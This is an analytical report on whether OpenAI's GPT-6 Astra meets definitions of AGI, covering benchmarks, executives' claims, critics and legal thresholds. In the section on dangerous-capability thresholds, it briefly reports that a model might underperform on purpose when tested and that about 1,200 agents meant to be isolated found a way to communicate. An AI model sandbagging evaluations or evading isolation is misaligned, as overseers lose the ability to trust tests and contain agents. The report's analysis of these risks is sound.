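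OpenAI's success rates don't show whether agents outperform people, because the company didn't publish how often its researchers complete the same tasks. It asked 28 researchers whether they would rather have its newest internal model or a mid-career engineer with a model from 2024, and 27 chose the new model. They preferred the model to a worker, but the question was about help for a researcher who is still in charge, and the same researchers complained of careless output that they had to check closely.

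An employer might want a success rate well above 50%. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates that Google's agents reach 80% only on tasks of about nine minutes, and OpenAI's only on tasks of about 16 minutes, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for unclear tasks and faulty tools. An eight-hour day contains 53 nine-minute tasks, and at 80% success someone would have to find and redo about 11 of them.

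Naam also says that extrapolations from METR's tests overstate the 80% horizon at these companies by a factor of more than 30. Part of this gap comes from how METR and the companies measure a task's length. An expert who knows the project might finish in 20 minutes what takes METR's freelancers three hours, so the same work counts as a much shorter task inside a company. Naam accepts that this could account for a factor of up to ten, but not the rest. He is right more broadly that tests made of tidy tasks with checkable answers tend to overstate a system's ability.

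Other tests cover more kinds of work but are less informative about how systems compare with workers. AGI Society lists the results OpenAI has reported for Astra, including 41.4% on AutomationBench, 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use. These percentages are shares of each test, so comparing Astra with office workers would require the workers' scores too. If they would score 30% on AutomationBench, Astra far outperforms them, but if they would score 95%, it falls far short. The Next Web reports that OpenAI revised five of its published figures after the launch.

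A direct test of the Charter's definition would need a sample of jobs from the whole economy, a way to weight them by value, and results from people who do those jobs for a living. METR has results from skilled people, though mostly in three technical fields, and OpenAI's tests use real jobs, but only jobs at OpenAI. Neither covers physical work such as nursing or plumbing, which is also missing from AGI Society's list of the areas in which evaluators had tested Astra by September.

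### Abilities that belong to different systems

AGI Society checked two executives' claims that AGI had arrived with Astra by comparing Astra's results with a long list of proposed tests of general intelligence. These range from Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, to modern tests of agents. The paper found that none of them is generally accepted. Several are closer to the Charter's definition of AGI than any test OpenAI reported. Nils Nilsson's employment test, for example, requires a machine to do the jobs that people are paid to do, and the coffee test attributed to Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak requires a robot to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen.

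AGI Society's table lists "prior GPT evidence" as Astra's result for both the imitation game and the Lovelace Test, which a machine passes by creating something its designers can't account for. That evidence comes from earlier models. Astra may well be able to do whatever they did, but new models are sometimes worse than older ones at particular tasks, so a careful evaluator would repeat the tests.

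OpenAI says that an internal model more capable than Astra produced the Navier–Stokes proof, and that Astra only formalised and checked it. AGI Society accepts the proof as relevant evidence of what OpenAI is developing, but not as evidence that Astra could have found it, since checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one.

The same reasoning applies to physical work. AGI Society's survey includes research by Waymo that compares the crash rates of its driverless cars with those of human drivers. If Waymo's cars drive better than people and Astra writes better software than people, AI can do both jobs, but neither system can do both. Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage have proposed ten very different tasks, and regard success at eight as strong evidence of generality. If two systems each completed a different four, neither would meet that threshold.

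A company could try to solve this by connecting the systems, but it could fairly count their abilities together only after someone had tested the combined product. The test is necessary because a team of agents can do much worse than one of them alone, as Kim and colleagues found. Without an engineer choosing the model for it, the product would have to recognise a mathematical problem that needs the stronger model, give that model all the information it needs, and use the answer correctly.

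## Who has said that AGI has arrived, and by what definition?

Several executives, academics and writers have said since 2023 that AGI has arrived, mostly as a personal opinion. No company board appears to have formally determined that it has. Some of the claims were about one model and others were about language models in general, and the two most prominent claims of September 2026 did not define AGI.

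| Date | Speaker and role | Definition | Subject of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford | Ability to do things outside the training task | Language models in general |
| December 2024 | Vahid Kazemi, OpenAI technical staff | "Better than most humans at most tasks" | OpenAI's models, especially o1 |
| January 2026 | Robin Sloan, novelist | Generality, at no set level of skill | Language models in general |
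| Early 2026 | Chen and colleagues, academics | Broad performance, by their critics' account | Language models in general |
| March 2026 | Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia | Building a company worth $1 billion, even briefly | Systems of agents |
| September 2026 | Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI | None | Perhaps the model GPT-6 Astra |
| September 2026 | Jensen Huang | None | GPT-6 Astra |

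### Claims before September 2026

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig based their 2023 claim on language models' ability to do things nobody had directly trained them to do. In Musser's article, Agüera y Arcas suggests that language is "AGI-complete", meaning that a system that masters it gains much broader abilities, because predicting text requires so much knowledge of the world.

Musser objects that language and reasoning can be separated in people, since someone with brain damage can lose the ability to speak or understand words and still do mathematics or compose music. Agüera y Arcas replies that the two aren't cleanly divided in language models. His definition requires breadth but no particular level of skill, so a model could meet it while giving bad advice on almost every subject.

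Kazemi set a higher standard in December 2024, shortly after OpenAI released the full version of its reasoning model o1. He wrote on X that in his opinion the company had already achieved AGI. He conceded that its models were not better than any human at any task, but thought they were better than most humans at most tasks. This standard resembles the Charter's definition but is much easier to meet, because most people have no experience of most jobs. It also omits the Charter's requirement of high autonomy. OpenAI didn't adopt Kazemi's view, and it had earlier rejected Musk's claim in court that GPT-4 was AGI.

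In January 2026 Sloan wrote that "generality has been achieved" (quoted in Willison 2026). He contrasts language models with earlier landmarks that each had a single purpose, such as AlphaGo, which played Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. His claim doesn't depend on which company's model became general first, so a weakness in one product wouldn't refute it.

Chen and colleagues argued in *Nature* that AGI already existed. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus replied in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, accusing them of changing the term's historical meaning.

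Huang first made the claim in March, in answer to a question from the podcaster Lex Fridman. Fridman defined AGI as a system that could essentially do Huang's job, by starting, growing and running a successful technology company worth more than $1 billion. He asked whether this was five, ten or 20 years away. "I think it's now," Huang replied, adding "I think we've achieved AGI."

Huang then relied on the exact wording of Fridman's question, pointing out that Fridman had said a billion and "you didn't say forever" (Jacobs, 2026, *"We've achieved AGI," says Nvidia CEO, but his own examples suggest otherwise*). He had in mind an agent that creates an instantly successful app that fades after a couple of months. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero.

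Huang's version drops the hardest part of Fridman's definition, which was running the company. It could also be met by luck. If 100,000 agents each launched an app and one app was briefly worth $1 billion, AGI would count as achieved even if the other 99,999 failed. That one success would be little evidence that an agent could run a company.

### How close OpenAI's leaders thought they were

Brockman had been more cautious than Huang that spring. "I'd say I'm basically 70 to 80% there," he told a podcast. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* treats this as his estimate of how close AGI was, but it could also mean he was 70 to 80% persuaded that AGI had arrived. He expected AGI within a couple of years, still uneven but able to do almost any intellectual task people do on a computer. In Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, he said that text models were "going to go to AGI", so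 he didn't think OpenAI needed a different kind of technology.

Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, gave a similar estimate in TIME's *Inside OpenAI's Reboot* (Heath, August 26, 2026), saying that the company was about 80% of the way to AGI. Infobae's *Qué es la inteligencia artificial general* (2026) points out that this was an internal estimate, since no scale exists for measuring progress toward AGI.

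The 80% figure is hard to interpret even as an estimate. OpenAI was then almost 11 years old, so at a steady pace the remaining 20% would take more than two and a half years. In the same article, however, Altman expected to have a system he considered AGI within about four months. Chen may have expected progress to speed up, or he and Altman may have been thinking of different things. Altman considered inventing something new to be the ability closest to AGI, and he hoped Astra would be the first OpenAI model to do it in a significant way.

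TIME also watched 16 agents divide a research-level mathematics problem, work on different parts and combine the results into a possible proof. This is the closest these claims come to a system of several parts, but OpenAI presented the demonstration as a sign of what its next models could do, and the agents may all have run on the same model.

### What Brockman said about Astra

OpenAI released Astra on September 3, eight days after Chen's estimate appeared. Brockman spoke about it in a briefing for reporters and in a longer interview that Stratechery, a technology newsletter, recorded before the announcement.

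OpenAI president Greg Brockman said "In some ways I would say we're into the AGI era now" near the end of Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. He added that the model to do it might have been the previous one, Astra or the next one, but that "somewhere in there" OpenAI would "cross most people's AGI threshold". He was thus less sure that AGI itself had arrived. If the next model is the first to cross that threshold, Astra isn't AGI by most people's standards.

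Brockman gave no definition and called AGI "almost this blurry thing". The interviewer suggested that it might require a model that keeps learning after training. Brockman replied that the real question is whether a system can learn from its user and adapt to what the user needs. He considered it a detail whether the system's memory is in the weights or in a scratchpad, a file where the model writes notes. By that standard, the harness counts as part of the intelligence, and a system whose weights never change could be AGI.

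Brockman described Astra as "first and foremost a model release", while saying that models and products blur together. He most emphasised its ability to use a computer. Until recently, an agent could operate a program only if an engineer had written a connector for it, and a lot of software has nothing to connect to. Astra can look at the screen and use the program as a person would, which Brockman called "almost this universal connector". This matches his standard from the spring, which covered work on a computer but not nursing or plumbing.

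He was bolder in the briefing. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) reports that he said it would be reasonable to call Astra the first AGI, and that AGI had come in bits and pieces instead of the one big moment he had once predicted. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. His plainest statement, "For me personally, I do think we're there", also comes from the briefing, although AGI Society credits it to the Stratechery interview.

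In an exchange that Siegler quotes from The New Stack, a reporter asked Brockman whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI. He answered that the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger. He didn't say no, but he would have said yes if he were announcing a formal determination.

### Did OpenAI declare AGI under its Charter?

OpenAI did not declare AGI on its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*. The page calls Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" and uses "AGI" only in the names of the ARC-AGI tests. It doesn't cite the Charter's definition or argue that Astra meets it. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* also found no formal claim in the launch materials that Astra is AGI.

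However, some news reports attributed the claim to OpenAI, including Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra* and Franzen's (2026) *'Welcome to the AGI era'*. Franzen wrote that the company says Astra likely marks the onset of AGI, and added the Charter's definition in the same sentence. Brockman is OpenAI's president and was speaking at its own briefing, so the attribution is understandable, but neither article quotes him applying the Charter's definition to Astra. Musser's report that OpenAI said AGI may have arrived also fits Brockman's remarks better than anything on the launch page.

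Reporters who covered the launch used different definitions of AGI. Franzen used the Charter's. *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) used OpenAI's later phrase, "generally smarter than humans". Forlini wrote that OpenAI had once defined AGI as a system able to do all economically valuable work at least as well as people, but the Charter's word is "most". A system that outperformed people at 60% of paid work would meet the definition Franzen used but fall far short of the one Forlini gave.

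Neither these reports nor OpenAI's launch page mentions a determination by the board of the nonprofit or of the public benefit corporation. Brockman's remarks to reporters could not substitute for a board decision. The boards had little reason to make one, since the AGI clause with Microsoft had apparently ended in April.

If OpenAI had wanted to argue that Astra met the Charter's definition, its most relevant evidence would have been GDPval, the company's own test of economically valuable work. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* reports that the launch materials left it out. A high score would not have settled the question, because GDPval tests separate computer tasks, not whole jobs. The omission doesn't show that Astra did badly, but a company making a claim about economically valuable work would normally publish the result.

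OpenAI's other leaders did not repeat Brockman's claim. Days before the launch, Altman called AGI "a very poorly defined term" and, at best, "an irrelevant marketing term". Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki published an essay about Astra called "An Alien Mind", in which he wrote that AI can only "simulate facets of human behaviour", according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities*. Chen's figure was 80% and Brockman was personally convinced, so it is hard to identify a company-wide position on AGI.

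By early December, OpenAI did not seem to have formally declared that AGI had arrived or withdrawn Brockman's remarks. Its main statement of the autumn, on November 30, was about superintelligence. Altman has forecast a system he would consider AGI by the end of the year.

### Huang's second announcement

A few days after the launch, Huang wrote on social media that "AGI has arrived" with Astra. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* points out that this was his second such declaration in 2026. AGI Society notes that he gave no definition of AGI or test for it.

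The two announcements are hard to reconcile, because AGI could not have arrived with a new model in September if agents had already achieved it by March. Huang may have adopted a higher standard in the meantime, which would be reasonable because his March standard was so low, but he didn't say what the new one was.

Investors largely ignored the news. Economists told Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, that if AI were about to cause explosive growth, real interest rates (rates minus inflation) should rise. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now, and companies that expect a boom want to borrow and build.

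This is evidence against an imminent boom of the kind Nadella associated with AGI, though markets have been wrong before. It is very weak evidence against AGI in Agüera y Arcas's sense, because a bond trader could agree that language models are general and still expect companies to take 20 years to reorganise around them.

### Disagreements about what Astra can do

Some experts who rejected the September claims made testable predictions. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age that he would be amazed if Astra matched all human cognitive abilities (*OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree*, 2026). He confidently predicted that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Astra had done extremely well on ARC-AGI-3, but Walsh considered it a test of only one part of intelligence.

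Walsh is probably right about the eight-year-old, but his standard is stricter than most. A system could outperform people at most paid work and still fail at something a child finds easy. His prediction is a good argument against the claim that Astra can do everything people can, but a much weaker one against the claim that it meets the Charter's definition.

Goertzel, who has used Astra, told Musser that it worked faster than he did but did nothing he couldn't do himself, and that it lacked a creative spark. His experience is useful but limited evidence, because he is an expert working in his own field, and a system that could do everything he does there, faster, would already outperform most people at that work. The evidence on creativity is mixed, since OpenAI reports that Astra helped prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 186 apart. The previous best bound was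 240.

Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, objects to how much training these systems need. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system would have read far less than a person and would learn and reason much better. Chollet's definition rests on a similar idea. Astra's training run used more than 100,000 processors, so it doesn't meet Bach's standard. But an employer who wants a contract checked has no reason to care how much the system had to read.

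Marcus answered Huang by referring to the ten tasks that he and Miles Brundage had set for a bet about where AI would be at the end of 2027. The tasks are:

- Following the plot of a new film, including its twists and jokes
- Understanding the characters and conflicts of a new novel
- Writing short biographies without inventing facts
- Learning the basics of almost any new video game within hours
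- Writing persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases
- Writing more than 10,000 lines of code without bugs
- Converting published mathematical proofs into a form that software can check
- Writing books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize
- Writing screenplays good enough for an Oscar
- Making scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize

Marcus and Brundage require only eight successes, but a system still has to succeed at one or more of the three prize-level tasks to pass. That would be very impressive, since hardly any person could do it, let alone also write 10,000 lines of perfect code. A system that fails the test could therefore still be as general as a person.

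Astra has relevant results on some of these tasks. It put the Navier–Stokes proof into a form that software could check, though the task requires a system to do this for arbitrary proofs. Tom's Hardware reports that it can finish the game *Portal* in a few hours. *Portal* came out in 2007, and Astra's training data probably included instructions for beating it, so its performance in the unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 games is better evidence that it can learn a new game. Prize-level writing would be the hardest to settle, because Marcus and Brundage could read the same novel by the system and disagree about whether it deserved a Pulitzer.

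### Disagreements about the word

Other critics object to the definitions of AGI, so they would not change their minds if Astra passed another test. Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that she didn't believe Astra was AGI because no definition was stable enough to judge it by. She asked which people "generally smarter than humans" refers to, and what tools and memory the system may use. She also objected to the Charter's definition because it depends on wages, regulation and whatever else a society chooses to reward.

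Evaluators of assembled systems disagree on the questions Johnson asks about tools and memory. But her conclusion goes a little too far. If no definition of AGI is stable enough, she can conclude that the claim about Astra has no clear meaning, but not that Astra isn't AGI.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues think "AGI" once had a clear enough meaning, flexible competence in new situations, which later writers weakened by substituting test scores or economic value. They call it a basic confusion to treat strong performance on individual, often well-known tasks as intelligence. On this view, even a system that met the Charter's definition might not be AGI, because the Charter defines AGI by the work a system can do.

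Their history is incomplete, because in 1997 Gubrud had already tied the term to replacing people at work. Their argument about well-known tasks is stronger, since a model may have seen similar questions in training. It applies less to the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, which Astra played only after they had written their reply.

Agüera y Arcas and Walsh could agree about everything Astra can and can't do and still disagree about whether it is AGI. Agüera y Arcas considers a model general if it can attempt an open-ended range of tasks, even if it does some of them badly, while Walsh thinks one trivial failure is enough to show that it hasn't matched people. Walsh and Brockman may disagree about the facts as well, since Brockman expects AI to handle almost anything people do on a computer.

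### What the speakers stood to gain

Huang had the most obvious financial interest, because Nvidia sells the processors that companies use to train and run models like Astra. In March, days before his first AGI claim came out, he said he would be "deeply alarmed" if an engineer earning $500,000 did not use at least $250,000 worth of AI-generated text and code. Much of that money would go toward chips.

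Brockman was launching a product, and OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public. Siegler thinks AGI has become a marketing term that OpenAI can use without any downside. Talk of AGI does have fewer consequences now that it can't affect Microsoft's rights, but a company that says it has built something so powerful still invites regulators to ask whether it can control it. OpenAI admitted at the launch that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

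Critics have interests too. Marcus has argued for more than two decades that this approach to AI won't produce general intelligence, and he would be embarrassed if it did. He also stands to win or lose a bet with Brundage.

These interests affect how much anyone should rely on a speaker's word, but they don't make a claim false. Huang would have had a reason to announce AGI whether or not Astra was AGI, so his announcement by itself is almost no evidence that it was. Astra's test results are equally good evidence whether Huang or Marcus quotes them.

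## What could contracts and laws use instead of the word AGI?

Contracts and laws can tie obligations to a date, a sum of money, the computing power used to train a model, or a result on an agreed test. None of these is a measure of general intelligence, so the obligations may take effect too early or too late. But even two sides that distrust each other can usually agree on when one of these thresholds has been reached.

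### Should AGI carry obligations at all?

In August 2025, while OpenAI's contract with Microsoft still depended on AGI, Altman told CNBC that AGI was "not a super-useful term". *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift* (Goldman, 2025) contrasts this with his statement in January that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI. Altman explained at a conference covered in AI Magazine's *The Future of AI* (2025) that people define AGI differently, and that even the same person often uses more than one definition. If so, two companies could sign a contract about AGI in good faith and discover years later that they had agreed to different things.

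Nadella called it "nonsensical benchmark hacking" for a company to award itself an AGI milestone. A better definition would not answer his objection, because the company would still decide whether it had met the definition. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* reports that Altman and Pachocki wanted to build a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028 and planned to define what that meant when the time came, which would replace one undefined milestone with another.

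Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, thinks companies have a motive for dropping the word. He told Goldman that Altman's remark was a way to avoid regulation while OpenAI kept building more powerful models, and compared Altman to a cocaine salesman who says it is unclear whether cocaine is really a drug. If companies can persuade people to abandon a category, legislators will find it harder to regulate what belongs to it.

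Tegmark's comparison is a better argument for replacing the word "AGI" with precise terms than for defending it. Drug laws list cocaine by name, so a court doesn't have to decide what counts as a drug, and a chemist can test whether a powder is cocaine. Nobody has a comparable test for AGI. A legislator who shares Tegmark's worry would do better to name something an inspector can measure.

### How legislators have defined AGI and superintelligence

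Congress used the term without defining it in the US defence authorisation act for 2026, which became law in December 2025. Section 1535, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), requires the Pentagon to form a committee of senior officials to plan for advanced AI, including systems that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence". The section defines only "artificial intelligence" and "innovation ecosystem".

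In *S. 2604* (2025), an earlier bill for much the same committee, Senator Mike Rounds defined AGI as AI "systems with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks", as distinct from narrow systems for specific tasks. An assembled system could meet this definition, since it doesn't mention models and requires only "potential". The final law omitted the definition, but this did little harm because officials can plan for AGI without agreeing on whether it exists.

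The word may even be useful in a law of this kind. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, argue that the committee could push the Pentagon to do planning it might otherwise neglect. They also warn that the committee has no staff or budget of its own and might meet only three or four times before its report is due. As of June 30, 2026, they had found no public sign that the Pentagon had set up the committee by the April deadline.

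Two other bills define "artificial superintelligence" in words that many people would use for AGI. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, applies the term to an AI that meets all three of these conditions: it can work autonomously for long stretches in pursuit of broad objectives, it can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains or tasks", and it may be able to modify itself in ways that could plausibly escape human control. An AI that can "easily be modified" to meet all three also counts.

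Little depends on that definition, though, because the bill uses training compute to identify the most advanced systems, which developers would have to submit for government testing. The tests would then help Congress judge whether superintelligence was likely to arise. This division is sensible because a developer could tell whether the law applied to it without first defining superintelligence.

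Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar propose a much stricter law. Their bill, summarized in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, would prohibit any AI system that equals or surpasses people's mental abilities across "a broad range of domains or tasks", and any system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. People who broke the ban could get up to 20 years in prison.

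"A broad range" is a lower bar than "most", and a prosecutor could argue that several products already on sale had passed it. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) describes the test as exceeding human ability and doesn't mention matching it. A system exactly as good as a competent adult would be legal under that version, but its developers could go to prison under the summary's version. American courts can strike down a criminal law if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids, so the definition would need to be much clearer to support such penalties. The newspaper says the bill is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

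The US government has given "super intelligence" a much weaker meaning. On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to use the term in place of "artificial intelligence". Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that for now the two terms mean the same thing in law. The existing definition, set out in Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"*, covers machine-based systems, such as spam filters, that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a new definition, but only Congress can enact it.

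### Dates and sums of money

| Trigger | Who decides | How a company could game it | Effect of joining existing models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Nobody needs to | Hold a product back until the date passes | None |
| Sum of money | Accountants | Move revenue to another year or company | Counts if the system earns money |
| Training compute | The developer, with checks by a regulator | Train several smaller models | Can avoid the threshold |
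| Dangerous capability | Usually the developer | Test weakly, or test each model alone | Can cross it, if someone tests the whole system |
| Share of work automated | Evaluators or statisticians | Choose easy tasks | Can cross it |
| Expert judgement | A panel or a regulator | Choose friendly experts or withhold evidence | Depends on what the experts may examine |

A date is the simplest trigger. Under Section 1535, the Pentagon's report is due on January 31, 2027, and the committee's authority ends on December 31 of that year. Both dates hold whether or not anyone has built AGI. If AGI arrives in 2028, Congress will have to create another committee to deal with it.

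Companies can still plan around a date. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models runs through 2032. If OpenAI had a major new system ready in November 2032, it might gain by waiting two months to release it. But it couldn't end the licence early by making an announcement, as it could have tried to under the old AGI clause.

California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models that took effect in January 2026, uses revenue to decide which developers have the strictest duties. These duties apply to "large frontier developers", those with revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The law counts the revenue of affiliated companies too, so a developer can't avoid the duties by splitting into smaller companies. Revenue is much easier to verify than the "ability" to earn $100 billion in profit that OpenAI and Microsoft once used. But a small laboratory could build something dangerous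 before it had any customers, and the strictest duties wouldn't apply to it.

### Why a compute threshold can miss an assembled system

A law can set a threshold for training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Under the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", roughly a risk of large-scale harm across the EU, if its training took more than 10^25 operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros). According to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), the developer must then notify the Commission's AI Office within two weeks. The developer calculates the number of operations and can often do so before training starts, which gives everyone time to prepare.

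The Act defines systems separately from models. The official text, the European Commission's *Article 3*, defines an AI system as a "machine-based system" that operates with some autonomy and infers from its inputs how to produce outputs. A system assembled from existing language models clearly qualifies, but the 10^25 threshold applies only to models.

Suppose three companies each train a model with 8 × 10^24 operations. A fourth company connects the models and trains a small router with 10^22 operations. The combined training compute is about 2.4 × 10^25, more than twice the threshold, but no single model reaches it. The compute threshold therefore doesn't require any of the four companies to notify the AI Office, even if the combined system can do things that none of the three models can do alone.

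The European Commission's rule on modified models doesn't close this gap. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a model developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. Here that would be about 2.7 × 10^24 operations, roughly 270 times what the fourth company used, and that company didn't change the models' weights anyway. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, the original developers keep the duties for their models, and the company that builds the system takes on the duties for systems. The duties for systems depend mostly on what the system is for, such as screening job applicants, and much less on how capable it is.

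The gap is smaller for systems built from the best models, since each of those is likely to be over the threshold already, and its developer must then assess and reduce its risks. But a developer may not know that a customer has connected its model to two competitors' models, in which case it can't test the combination.

SB 53 has the same gap and a higher threshold. It applies to "frontier models", which took more than 10^26 operations to train, including any later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is someone who has trained or started to train such a model. A company with $10 billion in revenue that only connected other companies' models would not be a frontier developer, however capable its product was.

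Hawley and Blumenthal also chose 10^26 operations, but their bill applies the figure to "systems" and defines a system as "a particular model, program, or tool". A program that connects three models could therefore be a system. The bill doesn't make clear whether the compute used to train the three models counts as the program's training compute. If it doesn't, the program falls outside the law, but if it does, a student's homework app that sends questions to one very large model might be an "advanced artificial intelligence system". The student could then be fined at least $1 million a day for releasing the app without joining the testing programme.

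A compute threshold also becomes outdated as training methods improve. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every year, a model that takes 2 × 10^25 operations to train today could be matched in two years with only 5 × 10^24, which is below the EU's threshold. Someone therefore needs the power to change the number. The AI Act gives the Commission that power. Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the energy secretary could propose a new definition, but Congress would have to approve it by joint resolution, which could take years.

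### Dangerous capabilities

A threshold based on what AI can do relates more directly to the reason for regulating it. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for deciding when a model is safe to release, sets "high" and "critical" levels for biological and chemical research, cybersecurity and AI research. Under the April 2025 version, a model reaches the critical level in cybersecurity if, for example, it can use tools to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Google DeepMind has similar thresholds, called "critical capability levels".

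A group of OpenAI's own staff determines whether a model has crossed a threshold, so the company is again evaluating its own product. It could give the model too little time, poor tools or badly written instructions, and then report that the model had failed. The model might also do worse on purpose if it could tell it was being tested.

OpenAI's wording covers a model together with its tools, which is better than testing the model alone, but it still covers only one model at a time. The attack on Hugging Face in July came from a combination of models. According to Not For Private Gain, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Testing one agent alone wouldn't have revealed what they could do together. Evaluators would have had to test a large group of connected agents, in an environment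 much more secure than the one OpenAI used.

The framework also had no safeguards ready for models at the critical level. OpenAI had planned to write them before any model reached that level, but it designated Astra critical for cybersecurity without having done so. Not For Private Gain describes the measures the company then took, such as isolated testing and restricted network access, as improvised. OpenAI announced on August 18 that it would update the framework. A contract could fail in the same way if the parties agreed on a threshold but put off deciding what would happen when it was reached.

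SB 53 gives these policies some legal force, because a large developer must publish a safety framework and can face penalties for breaking it. But the developer writes the framework. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53 and the EU's code of practice. Not For Private Gain considers it a weaker version of the Preparedness Framework. The new framework leaves out the commitment to stop developing a model that reaches the critical level, and it mostly covers models that OpenAI releases, whereas the Preparedness Framework also covers models it uses internally. If a company can be penalized only for breaking promises in the framework it publishes to comply with the law, it has a good reason to put its most demanding promises in a different document.

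The White House accord that six technology companies signed in September takes a similar approach. As Arnold & Porter describe it, the companies agreed to monitor their models' abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity, and to have an outside auditor and an independent board committee check that the controls work. The accord is voluntary and addressed to every company "training and deploying frontier models". A company that assembles a system from other people's models without training any could reasonably conclude that the accord isn't addressed to it.

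### Share of work and expert judgement

A trigger based on the share of work that AI can do would be closest to the Charter. METR's working definition of AGI also concerns work, but a lawyer adapting it for a contract would have to define "automates". If a system could do 80% of office work but employers used it for only 30%, it would pass a test of ability but fail a test of use. A test of use would also let the seller delay the trigger by raising its prices.

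This kind of trigger treats assembled systems fairly, because it doesn't depend on how many models did the work. But economy-wide statistics can't show which company's system met the threshold. If 40 companies' products each automated 2% of office work, the total would be 80%, and a contract with one of the companies shouldn't change because of what the other 39 had sold. So the parties would have to test a particular product on a sample of jobs.

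The EU supplements its compute threshold with experts, who can consider things that a single number misses. The European Commission can classify a model as posing systemic risk under criteria in Annex XIII of the AI Act, with or without an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The criteria include how many people use the model, how autonomous it is and which tools it can access. So a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations isn't necessarily exempt, although the classification would still cover only the model and not the system around it.

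The scientists who advise the Commission work from published criteria, unlike the panel in OpenAI's October 2025 agreement with Microsoft, and the Commission has no revenue at stake. US legislators have also considered outside experts. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a draft from June, has a section on audits by "independent verification organizations". Much would depend on who chose and paid the auditors, because lenient auditors would attract more clients than strict ones if developers could pick their own.

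### What a workable clause would have to specify

Suppose a developer licenses its technology to a cloud company for $2 billion a year, and they agree that the fee will halve once the technology does most office work better than professionals. If the contract says only "once AGI is achieved", they could end up in court over whether that has happened. To avoid a lawsuit, they would need to agree when they sign on the unit they are assessing, the test, the judge, the evidence and the route of appeal.

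The clause should apply to a whole system, including its harness, tools, memory and any models from other companies. The developer should have to name one version and leave it unchanged during the test. The clause could require the system to accept any task through one interface and choose the right model itself, so that the developer can't count separate products as one system. The clause should also cover systems that the developer uses only internally. Basumallik and colleagues point out a similar gap elsewhere in the defence act, which requires the Pentagon to assess an AI system only if it has at least 500 users a year, although some of the most powerful systems may have very few.

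No contract of this kind could cover a network of agents that belong to hundreds of companies. *Distributional AGI Safety* suggests that general intelligence might emerge in such a network at no clear moment, so regulators may need to watch trends as well as thresholds. For instance, they could track the hardest tasks that groups of agents complete and look for clusters of agents that keep working together. Such monitoring would be useful as a warning, but it is a poor basis for deciding when one company owes another money.

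For the test, the parties could draw 400 tasks from a fixed list of office jobs, chosen so that each task represents the same amount of pay. Professionals and the system would both do every task, and graders who didn't know who had produced which result would pick the better one. A system exactly as good as the professionals would win about 200. It would win 220 or more by luck about one time in 40, so 220 would be a reasonable pass mark.

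The clause would also have to limit how often the developer could test the system. If the system took a new test every month for a year, it would have more than a one in four chance of passing at least once even if it were no better than the professionals. Allowing one attempt every six months would keep that risk low, and using new tasks each time would stop the developer from getting the system to pass by training it on the old ones.

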